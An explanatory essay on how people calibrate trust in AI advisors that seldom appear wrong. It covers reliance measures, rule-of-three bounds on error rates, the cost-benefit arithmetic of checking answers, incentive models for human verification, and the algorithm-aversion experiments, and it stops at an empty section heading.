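# How people calibrate trust in advisors that appear flawless or superhuman

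## What it means to trust an advisor that never seems wrong

Trust calibration means matching how much a person relies on an advisor to how reliable the advisor is. Researchers first studied it in people who operated automated equipment, such as autopilots and plant controllers, and now study it in people who take advice from artificial intelligence (AI). The problem changes when the advisor hardly ever appears to be wrong. Suppose a bookkeeper has asked an AI system 300 tax questions in the past year. All 300 answers looked right, and nothing that happened later suggested otherwise. Checking the 301st answer against the tax code would take her twenty minutes. Her experience with the system is a reason to skip the check, but a weaker one than it seems, because some of the earlier answers may have contained mistakes she didn't notice.

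People seem to settle such questions largely by habit. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and arranged for three of the six answers to be wrong. A browser extension recorded which other pages people opened. Eighty-two of them consulted sources other than AI on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Those who trusted chatbots more checked less, but whether the answer was in fact correct made no detectable difference. (The researchers measured trust after the task, so the task itself may have colored it.)

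### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions are still used in work on AI advice, described trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is the person's behavior, including whether they follow the advice and whether they check it. The bookkeeper may trust the system and still look up the rule because her firm requires it, or doubt the system and act on its answer because the return is due at midnight. Lee and See named workload, self-confidence and lack of time among the factors that can make a person's behavior differ from their attitude.

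Questionnaires predict behavior only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Lee and See cite an older result in which, surprisingly, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward machines caught more of an automated system's failures (53.4%) than people who scored low (18.7%) when the system's reliability stayed constant.

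Calibration is the match between how much a person relies on an advisor and how reliable the advisor is in the case at hand. Lee and See applied the term to trust. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do and may lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and may lead to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers. Later researchers mostly measure behavior instead. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but experimenters measure them in largely the same way, by varying how trustworthy the tool is and recording how far people follow it.

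Lee and See added two requirements that matter greatly when an advisor is nearly perfect. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust applies to the particular function in use at the moment or only to the system as a whole. Say the AI system gets 99% of sales-tax questions right but only 70% of questions about foreign inheritances, and the bookkeeper's 300 questions were all about sales tax. Accepting nearly every answer has worked well for her so far. If the 301st question is about an inheritance, the same habit is badly calibrated, and she has seen nothing from the system that would warn her.

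Feedback, meaning information from outside the advisor on whether its answer was right, could warn her. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) offers a hypothesis about long-term use when feedback is scarce, in which satisfactory use raises reliance faster than the evidence warrants and severe failures are too rare to bring it back down. The paper introduces the term "calibration debt" for this possible effect. Experiments support the importance of feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an advisor that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right when people got no feedback.

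### How researchers score reliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior, usually unintentional, that also includes giving a system a task it should not have.

When the advice is a plain yes or no, every decision falls into one of four cells. The percentages below come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), in which 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable. An AI model also judged each price, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right about exactly 75% of them. The percentages are shares of all decisions by the 60 participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict.

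| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance: 50.8% | Underreliance: 24.2% |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance: 14.1% | Correct override: 10.9% |

These participants decided correctly 61.8% of the time. If they had accepted every verdict, they would have scored 75%, but they would also have followed all the wrong ones. A person can become more accurate without getting better at judging advice. Something similar happened in another group, who saw separate AI verdicts based on the cars' photographs and on their specifications, each with an explanation. This group was more accurate, at 66.9%. They accepted 77.4% of the right advice, against 67.8% in the first group, but rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice, against 43.8%. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the richer display made people agree with the AI more often,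 whether it was right or wrong.

A single accuracy score hides this, which is a reason to report separately how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Williams (2026) asks both questions in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, and regards the second rate as the critical one.

### The judge-advisor experiment

The four cells don't show whether the advice changed a person's answer. The car buyers saw the listing and the verdict together, so a person who "followed" the AI may have reached the same conclusion unaided. In the judge-advisor experiment, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley, a participant (the judge) answers a question alone, receives advice, then answers again. Any change between the two answers shows the influence of the advice.

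For numerical questions the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it outright. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students for the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. In his sample question, the judge's first estimate is 1905 and the advisor's is 1830. If she settles on 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advisor's estimate, a weight of 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so her error shrinks from 36 years to 16, even though the advisor's estimate was slightly further off than her first one.

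In Yaniv's first study, judges gave advice a mean weight of 0.27, when a weight of about 0.44 would have served them best. The advisors were other students, about as accurate as the judges, and nobody learned the right answers during the study. Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they can inspect the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons behind someone else's. Even this limited use of advice cut the average error from 56.2 years to 44.8.

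Weight of advice measures an advisor's influence but not whether the advisor deserved it. If an advisor were never wrong, the ideal weight would be 1, and any lower weight would reduce accuracy. Average weights can also mislead. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models the judge as doing one of the three things in its title, and a mean of 0.27 could come from 27 people in 100 who adopt the advice completely and 73 who ignore it.

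For questions with discrete answers, the same two-step design gives two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when they started out wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they started out right and the advice was wrong. Neither rate counts cases in which the person's first answer matched the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten took this approach, ten counted overreliance and underreliance in the older way, and two measured whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. They found no consensus on which approach to use. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices as participants.

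None of these measures works well on an advisor that seldom errs. Researchers can measure relative self-reliance only when the advice is wrong. Each car buyer judged 16 listings, and if the AI had been wrong once in a hundred cases, about 85% of the buyers would never have seen an error. Experimenters get around this by deliberately making the advisor err often. It was wrong on a quarter of the cars in Mishra and colleagues' study and on half the questions in Yazan and colleagues'. How well their findings apply to the bookkeeper's system is an open question.

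The scores are harder to apply to chatbots. They require one piece of advice, one decision and a known right answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues object that a conversation may have none of these. People revise over many turns, use only parts of an answer, and ask about careers or relationships, where there is no answer key. The researchers suggest tracking how much of the chatbot's text ends up in the user's own writing, whether the user opens the sources, and whether the user achieves their goal.

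### What "flawless" can mean

An advisor can seem flawless for quite different reasons, and what a sensible user should do depends on which of them applies.

An advisor that never seems wrong may make no errors at all. A pocket calculator doing addition comes close. Checking an advisor that makes no errors wastes time, and relying on it completely is perfect calibration.

An advisor that never seems wrong may still make rare errors, and a user can go a long time without being able to tell it from a perfect one. For example, an advisor that errs on average once in 500 answers has a better than even chance of getting 300 right in a row.

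An advisor that never seems wrong may still make silent errors, which pass as correct, and these need not be rare. Williams's account of legal drafting helps explain how they escape notice. A lawyer can look up a fabricated court case that appears in the text, but can discover that the system left out a controlling precedent only by redoing the research. To estimate how many such mistakes go unnoticed, an organization can plant known errors, called seeded errors, in the work and count how many are caught.

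The user may also lack the skill to find errors that a specialist would easily see. The bookkeeper could then ask a tax lawyer, but only if she knew she needed one. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, but people who felt more familiar with the topic did worse. Feeling familiar with a topic therefore seems to be a poor sign that someone can check an answer about it.

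Calling an advisor "superhuman" also implies that the user's own judgment on the same question is usually worse than the advisor's, so overriding the advice on a hunch does harm on average. Overriding can do harm even when the advisor is well below that level. The AI in the used-car study was wrong about one in four cars. The 240 participants overrode it in 30.5% of their decisions, and fewer than a third of those overrides were correct. Checking the advice is different because it brings in new information, as when a bookkeeper consults the tax code. With a truly superhuman advisor, there may be no independent source to consult. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that progress makes this problem worse, because as a system becomes more capable, its errors become rarer but its more convincing output makes them harder to detect.

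### Three predicted reactions

Researchers in separate fields have made three predictions about how people respond to such an advisor.

Researchers in human factors, the study of people working with machines, predict that people will rely too much on an advisor that never seems wrong. They describe automation complacency, which is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, and automation bias, which is following an automated cue instead of looking for evidence oneself. In their view, a long clean record is itself the hazard, because operators learn from it that checking is a waste of time.

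Research on judgment and decision-making is associated with the prediction that people will be suspicious of an advisor that never seems wrong. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose a human over a better algorithm, especially after they have seen the algorithm err. One proposed reason, from work on automation, is that people have a "perfect automation schema". They expect machines not to err, so the first visible error reduces their trust in a machine more than it would reduce their trust in a person. But in 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported an opposite effect, "algorithm appreciation", in which people give identical advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm.

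One prediction, drawn from robotics and the psychology of perception, is that people will feel uneasy about an advisor that never seems wrong. In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, but that this liking drops sharply when a robot is almost but not quite human. This drop is called the uncanny valley. Mori was writing about appearance and movement, so it is a long stretch to apply his idea to flawless answers.

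Much of the apparent conflict between these predictions comes from what each field measures. Studies of aversion typically record which advisor a person chooses or how much weight they give it. Monitoring studies record whether an operator detects a failure, and studies of the uncanny valley record liking. The bookkeeper could prefer the AI system to a colleague, miss its mistake on the 301st question and find its manner creepy, and each field would report a different one of these reactions. The measures are also not fully independent. Yazan and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot that wrote in a warm style with many emojis, and those participants agreed with its wrong answers more often than participants who saw the same answers in neutral prose.

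## What a run of correct answers can prove, and when checking pays

The bookkeeper's 300 good answers are evidence about how often the AI system errs. Suppose it gets a share p of questions wrong, independently of one another, and she would notice any mistake. The chance that she sees no mistake in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 questions, that chance is about two in ten million if the error rate is 5%, and 74% if it is 0.1%. Statisticians usually reject error rates that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance.

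### The rule of three

To find that line, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. This gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

upper 95% bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 300 answers the bound is 1% (0.99% without the approximation). A system with a 1% error rate would make three mistakes in 300 answers on average, and its chance of making none is about 5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule at a time when some were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models, where ruling out a 1% harm rate at this standard takes 299 harmless responses.

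The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, explains. This is easily mistaken for a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. To calculate that chance, the bookkeeper needs a starting belief about how likely each error rate is. If she began by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after 300 correct answers her best estimate of the chance that the next one is wrong would be 1 in 302, or 0.33%.

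Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that such a starting point is usually unrealistic, and that it matters more than usual when there are no failures. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-rays has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three allows a rate of up to 1.8% for the new agent. An analyst who expected it to resemble the old one, and was 95% sure beforehand that its rate was below 0.75%, would get an upper bound of 0.11%. Most of the difference between the two bounds comes from what the analyst believed before seeing the data.

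The rule also covers only those errors that someone notices. Suppose the bookkeeper notices a share d of the system's errors and the rest are silent. She then notices a mistake in a share pd of the answers, so the rule limits pd, and the bound on p itself becomes

upper 95% bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)

If she notices half of the errors, her 300 answers are consistent with an error rate of up to 2%. If she notices one in ten, the rate could be as high as 10%, which would mean about 30 wrong answers in the past year. If she notices none, a longer record doesn't help her. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a trial reports none. The bookkeeper would have trouble judging how thoroughly she has looked for errors, since estimating d requires knowing about mistakes she missed.

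### One in a thousand or one in a million

A run of correct answers quickly rules out high error rates but is almost useless for telling low ones apart. A system that errs once in a thousand answers has a 0.74 probability of getting 300 in a row right, compared with 0.9997 for a system that errs once in a million. The run is therefore only 1.35 times as likely under the better rate, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would end up 57% confident in the better one. Reaching ten-to-one odds in favor of the better rate would take about 2,300 correct answers in a row, or more than seven years at 300 answers a year.

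A visible error would be far more informative. One mistake in 300 answers is about 740 times as likely from the one-in-a-thousand system as from the one-in-a-million system. So a person who believed a machine was practically perfect is right to abandon that belief at the first error, and a sharp drop in trust isn't by itself a sign of prejudice against machines. But the error alone doesn't mean she should stop using the system, since an error rate of one in a thousand may still be much lower than her own.

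Developers who test AI systems before release face the same limit at a larger scale. Kaur considers two possible harm rates for a model, one half the other, and asks when a clean test result would at least double the odds that the lower rate is the true one. Even 100,000 independent test prompts can't achieve this if the higher rate is below about 14 in a million. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes one such approach. After finding that 2,000 runs of a model typically produced no failures, the researchers altered the model to make the failure more common, measured it there, and used the result to estimate the original rate. A customer who only consults a system can't use this method because she can't alter the model.

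Engineers of safety-critical software met the problem decades earlier. Regulations for civil aircraft asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what it would take to show that a program met such a target. They considered an observer with no prior opinion who has watched the program run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it survives another t hours is

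t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

so there is an even chance that it will run for as long again. By the same reasoning, 300 clean answers give the bookkeeper roughly even odds of another 300. For even odds of surviving a billion hours, the observer would need to have watched a billion hours already, or about 114,000 years. Nor does finding and fixing bugs get around this, because the common faults surface first and the rest become ever harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

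The bookkeeper may start out knowing that the developer's earlier models were reliable, or that the system scored well on professional exams. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this is evidence, but calculate that it is usually weaker than people think. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After five successes out of five, that is 86%. An observer can reach very high confidence after a clean run only if they were already very confident before it, in which case the run added little.

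Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but it was now unclear whether the procedure that marks each test result as right or wrong could be trusted. The problem of silent errors therefore applied to the test equipment too. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

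### Errors that cluster

The discussion so far has assumed that errors occur at random, but software usually fails on particular kinds of input. A user whose work never involves those inputs can go for years without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini therefore warned that a program's reliability varies considerably between users, and that a test predicts later performance only if its cases resemble the later ones.

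The bookkeeper's 300 questions were all about sales tax. Because none were about foreign inheritances, the rule of three gives no bound on her error rate for those. If ten of the 300 had been about inheritances, the exact upper bound on her error rate for them would still be 26%.

Even within sales tax, 300 questions may amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials. Suppose they depended on only 20 rules, and the system either has a rule right or gets it wrong every time. She has then seen 20 trials, and the 95% upper bound on the share of rules it has wrong is 14%. She has excellent evidence about those 20 rules but much less about the next one, so counting answers makes her knowledge look broader and more precise than it is.

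Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give other reasons why failures come in groups. A self-driving car may enter conditions in which it makes one mistake after another, or an initial failure may corrupt a program's internal state and make the next more likely. They worked out how much confidence a cautious assessor can justify when unsure whether the trials are independent. Surprisingly, if the assessor's initial confidence is too low, a growing run of successes will eventually reduce it. A highly reliable system would produce a long unbroken run, but a less reliable system whose successes and failures come in long streaks would often produce one too, and a cautious assessor has to take that possibility seriously. A related paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*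 (2022), warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

### What a check is worth

A 1% error rate may be a good reason to check every answer or no reason at all, depending on what an error costs and how good the check is. Let L be the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of a check. Let q be the chance that the check catches an error when there is one, and f the chance that it leads the user to override an answer that was right. If a wrongful override costs as much as an accepted error, the expected gain from checking is

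value of checking = pqL − (1 − p)fL − c

The first term is the loss the check prevents, the second is the loss it causes, and the third is the price of the check. The table uses a loss of $1,000, a check that costs $1, and a checker who catches half of all errors.

| Error rate (p) | Checker never overrides a right answer (f = 0) | Checker overrides 1% of right answers (f = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | +$4.00 | −$5.90 |
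| 1 in 1,000 | −$0.50 | −$10.49 |

If the checker never spoils a right answer (f = 0), checking is worthwhile as long as the system errs more than once in 500 answers. If the checker spoils just 1% of right answers, that threshold rises to about one in 46. It rises this much because right answers vastly outnumber wrong ones. At an error rate of 1%, the checker has 99 chances to spoil a right answer for every chance to fix a wrong one.

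When c is zero, the sign of the result depends only on p, q and f, so the formula can be applied to the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues. Given how often participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict rejected its wrong and right advice, overriding the AI would improve accuracy only if it were wrong more than 42% of the time, far more often than it was.

For a single decision, an uncertain user should put her average estimate of p into the formula, not the 95% bound. Winkler and colleagues illustrate the risk of using the bound with a case from one author's family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for certain rare metabolic disorders in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she was ill came out at 1.8%. With their average estimate of that rate,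 it was 5.3%, almost three times as high, so the supposedly cautious bound had understated the danger.

The bookkeeper's check takes twenty minutes, so c might be $15. Assume that L is still $1,000, q is still one half, and she never overrides a right answer. If she would have noticed every past error, her average estimate of p is the 0.33% calculated above, and a check loses more than $13 on average. If she notices only one error in ten, the same starting opinion and the same 300 answers give an average estimate of about 3.3%, and a check gains a dollar or two. Whether checking pays therefore depends on d, which she doesn't know and can't work out from her records, because they are identical in the two cases.

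Her p should also be the error rate for the kind of question in front of her. Suppose the system errs on one answer in a thousand overall, but all its errors fall in an unusual 5% of questions. The error rate among those questions is 2%. If each check costs $1 and she never wrongly overrides a correct answer, checking them gains an average of $9 each, while checking the rest wastes money. A user who can tell the two groups apart does better than one who checks everything or one who checks nothing.

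The formula leaves out what a check teaches the user about the system. If she never checks, she won't find out if p is higher than she thought. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) mentions a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little. An occasional thorough check can therefore be worth making even when its immediate value is negative.

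Treating q as fixed is also too simple, because people lose skills they don't practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) credits Singh and colleagues with a result in which workers gain skill by dealing with the AI's failures and lose it on the cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work a share γ ÷ (φp + γ) of cases themselves, where p is the AI's failure rate, φ is the rate of learning and γ is the rate of forgetting. If φ is ten times γ, people must work half of all cases when the AI fails on 10% of them, and 91% when it fails on 1%. The effect disappears only if checking a correct output teaches as much as diagnosing a failure.

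### When a better machine makes the pair worse

A better machine can, in theory, lead to worse decisions, because p affects whether people check the machine's answers. Dell'Acqua derives this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* from a short model of a recruiter who must accept or reject a job candidate.

A recruiter is assessing a candidate who is either good or bad. An AI gives the candidate a score between 0 and 1, and a parameter a sets the score's precision. At a = 1 the score is pure noise, and as a grows without limit the score becomes a perfect guide. The recruiter combines the score with the share of good candidates in the pool to get a probability that this one is good. She can then follow the AI or make the effort to find out the truth. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, and the effort subtracts C from her payoff. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when her probability lies between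 C and 1 − C, and outside that range she is sure enough to follow the AI.

More precision pushes her probabilities toward 0 or 1, so she makes the effort less often. The table shows the model's results for a pool in which half the candidates are good and the effort cost is 0.1.

| AI's accuracy alone | Cases in which the recruiter follows the AI without effort | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
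| 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 75% | 20% | 99.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 98.4% |
| 96.9% | 90% | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

As the AI improves, joint accuracy first falls and then rises. With a useless AI, the recruiter investigates every candidate and makes no mistakes. She also makes no mistakes with a perfect AI, even though she investigates nobody. When the AI is somewhere in between, she sometimes follows a confident score that is wrong.

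Two features of these numbers limit what the model implies about nearly perfect advisors. First, the dip is shallow when the effort cost C is low, because the recruiter delegates only when her chance of error is below C. At an effort cost of 0.3, an AI that is right 75% of the time lowers the pair's accuracy to 91%. Second, the pair's accuracy is lowest with an AI of middling quality, and beyond that point it rises as the AI improves. The recruiter gains throughout the table because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she gives up, but an employer who cares only about accuracy loses over the first part of the range.

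The perfect score at the top of the table depends on the assumption that human effort always yields the right answer. Dell'Acqua adopts it for simplicity and notes that if effort were fallible, the curve would be J-shaped, dipping and then rising above its starting point. The assumption is more fundamentally wrong for a superhuman advisor, because even a diligent recruiter would usually be right less often than the AI. The model fits best where people could do the job well but would rather not. Dell'Acqua tested it on 181 professional recruiters and reports that those with the better AI were less accurate.

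Qi and Wang reach a more favorable conclusion by letting the worker spend the time on other projects. Their worker divides limited effort among many projects to produce as much successful output as possible. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a more capable AI always increases output, because the worker takes on more projects. If the worker overrates the AI, output can fall over some range as the AI improves. If the worker underrates it, output still grows, but more slowly. Overestimating an AI is therefore the more dangerous mistake in this model. It is also the easiest mistake to make for a user who has seen no errors, as the silent-error version of the rule of three shows.

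*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows in a model that productivity can also suffer when workers' skills or the AI's unreliability depend on how people use the AI. All of these results concern rational agents in simplified settings, so they establish that a decline is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens or how large it is.

### Paying people to check

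An employer who wants workers to check more than they otherwise would can try to pay them for it. But the employer usually sees only the finished answer and can't tell whether anyone checked it.

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm pays her a bonus for every correct answer. As in the first table, a check costs her $1 and catches half of the errors. At an error rate of 1 in 100, checking raises the chance of a correct answer by half a percentage point, so the bonus must be at least $200 for checking to be worth $1 to her. Nearly every answer is correct whether she checks or not, so the firm would pay $200 on nearly every answer for a check that prevents $5 of expected loss. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the bonus must be at least $2,000, twice the cost of an error.

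Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon named this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, even when a person and an AI together would produce the best result, a firm may limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept the occasional failure, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The last response resembles a result from an earlier model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), where an organization that wants effort from its human agent is more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability.

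Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that a better payment scheme can't completely solve the problem. In their model, a worker who knows the AI's error rate and the payment rule chooses how much effort to make. More effort is more burdensome for the worker but catches more of the AI's errors. The employer observes only which answers turn out to be correct. They prove two theorems about the expected payment needed to keep effort above any fixed level.

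- If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers and the worker is neutral toward risk, expected pay must be at least C ÷ p, where C is a constant that depends on the required effort. (This C has nothing to do with Dell'Acqua's effort cost.) Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes this minimum ten times as large.
- If pay may depend on the pattern of correct answers in any way at all, provided that more correct answers never reduce it, expected pay must be at least μ⁻¹(C log(1/p)). Here μ is the worker's utility from money and μ⁻¹ is its inverse, the amount of money that yields a given utility. This minimum also grows without bound as p approaches zero.

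The second theorem covers spot checks of randomly chosen answers, prizes for overall accuracy, and bonuses for agreeing with other workers. Spot checks don't lower the expected payment, because a firm that verifies one answer in a hundred has to make the bonus on that answer a hundred times as large.

The two limits differ greatly in practice. For a risk-neutral worker, the general minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the linear minimum rises tenfold, but the general one rises by half. An actual scheme may cost more than these minimums. Still, they grow without bound only as the error rate approaches zero, and a firm whose AI errs once in a thousand answers might find a nonlinear scheme it can afford.

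The results also depend on payments never being negative. If the firm could fine the bookkeeper $200 for each mistake, it could pay her an ordinary wage and still make checking worthwhile. But few employees would or legally could accept such terms, and the necessary fine grows as errors become rarer. The model also assumes that checking never spoils a right answer and that workers respond only to money and effort, which leaves out professional pride, fear of dismissal and a sense of duty. It also leaves out pay based on anything other than accuracy in ordinary work. Yin and colleagues turn to such pay themselves, with bonuses for catching seeded errors.

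### When skipping the check is rational

For a user who bears the whole loss, it is rational to skip a check that costs more than it can be expected to save, which will often be the case with a reliable advisor. She will sometimes accept wrong advice, but she isn't necessarily overrelying on the advisor in the sense of making a poor decision. If the AI errs once in a thousand answers and the other figures stay as in the first table, a firm that checked everything would spend $1 for every 50 cents it saved. Having more users wouldn't by itself change that ratio, because losses and checking costs would grow in the same proportion.

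When someone else bears part of the loss from an error, the user's interest in checking differs from the employer's. Suppose an error costs the firm $1,000 but costs the bookkeeper only $100, in embarrassment and a smaller raise. At an error rate of 1 in 100, with no wrongful overrides, a $1 check is worth $4 to the firm if it bears the costs of both the error and the check. If the bookkeeper bears the cost of the check, she loses 50 cents by making it. At every error rate between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50, she skips checks that the firm would want made. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) identifies such misaligned incentives as a key driver of overreliance, and finds the gap largest where thinking is hard and rewards are low. Better training wouldn't close the gap, because the bookkeeper already judges her own interests correctly.

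The firm also won't always choose to close it. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model an AI that makes passable work much easier and excellent work only slightly easier. The extra pay needed to get excellent work then goes up, and firms may replace well-paid, careful jobs with low-paid, careless ones. This leaves workers worse off and in some cases also lowers the firm's profits.

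The public's interest can differ from both the firm's and the user's. A wrong answer may harm a client or a stranger who has no say in whether anyone checks it. If many users act on the same wrong answer at once, as when many lenders misjudge the same risk, the combined damage may be more than the sum of the separate losses. And a user who finds an error has information that could protect everyone else who uses the system, but she does all the work of checking and receives only her own share of the benefit. Each of these makes private checking too rare from society's point of view, even if every user knows the true error rate.

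The law can shift some of the loss back to the user. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies how to divide liability between an AI's manufacturer and its user when reliance on a prediction harms a third party. Liability raises the user's L in the formula, which can make checking worthwhile for her when p is low but q is reasonably high. If she can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, q is no higher than f, and no amount of liability will give the check a positive value.

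## Advice experiments in which the machine visibly erred

The best-known experiments on trust in algorithms gave people a machine that made frequent, visible mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. Each participant chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine a cash bonus. Three studies used forecasts of MBA students' class percentiles, and two used forecasts of how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The model and the human forecasters worked from the same information.

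Four of the studies varied what participants saw before they chose:

- In the control condition, they saw no forecasts.
- In the human condition, they saw a person's practice forecasts (usually their own) and learned the right answer after each one.
- In the model condition, they saw the model's practice forecasts and the right answers.
- In the model-and-human condition, they saw how both did on the same cases.

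All participants in Study 2 were in the model-and-human condition. In Study 4, the human forecaster was an earlier participant, while in the other studies people chose between the model's forecasts and their own.

| Study | Participants | Forecasts | Model's average error | Human's average error | Drop in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students | 22.1 | 26.6 | about 40 points |
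| 2 | 206 | Students | 22.6 | 28.6 | no comparison group |
| 3a | 410 | States | 4.5 | 8.9 | about 13 points |
| 3b | 1,036 | States | 4.3 | 8.3 | about 15 points |
| 4 | 354 | Students | 22.0 | 26.6 | about 24 points |

Errors are in percentiles for students and in ranks for states. The last column compares the model-and-human condition with the two conditions in which people didn't see the model's forecasts. It is an estimate from the paper's test statistics and group sizes.

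The model beat the human forecasters in every study, yet people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it. Seeing the human's forecasts didn't significantly reduce the share who chose the human, although the human's errors were larger.

The model's errors were obvious. In Study 1, participants could earn $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts earned $1.78 on average, so more than four in five missed that mark. In Study 3b, the model ranked only 6 of 50 states exactly right, while people in the control condition had expected it to get 30.4. They also overestimated themselves, expecting to get 16.7 right when the human forecasters got 2.2.

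People with such expectations should lower their opinion of the model once they see it perform. Choosing the worse forecaster is harder to defend. Participants in the model condition had some excuse, since they had never tried the task and didn't know how badly they would do. Those in the model-and-human condition had seen both records, and the model had outperformed 610 of the 741. Even these 610 chose the model less often than people who hadn't seen it perform, although the difference in Study 3a could have been due to chance.

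The participants' confidence ratings help explain their choices. In Study 1, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control condition and 2.49 in the model condition. People who had watched the model were, on average, about equally confident in it and in the human. But most people who were equally confident in the two bet on the human, so the model had to seem clearly better for people to choose it.

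People's confidence in their own forecasting also affected whether they chose the model. In Study 2, the researchers paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target. These participants chose the model less often than the others did. They were more confident in themselves but no less confident in the model. People were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger in Study 4 than over themselves in Study 1, though comparing separate studies gives weaker evidence.

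Dietvorst and colleagues wrote that people must accept an algorithm if its advantage is large enough, as with a model that predicts every outcome exactly. They also expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors are unseen or whose predictions are nearly perfect, and pointed to the acclaim Nate Silver received when his model correctly predicted the winner in all 50 states in the 2012 presidential election. Testing these assumptions would require an experiment with an error-free advisor.

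### Algorithm appreciation

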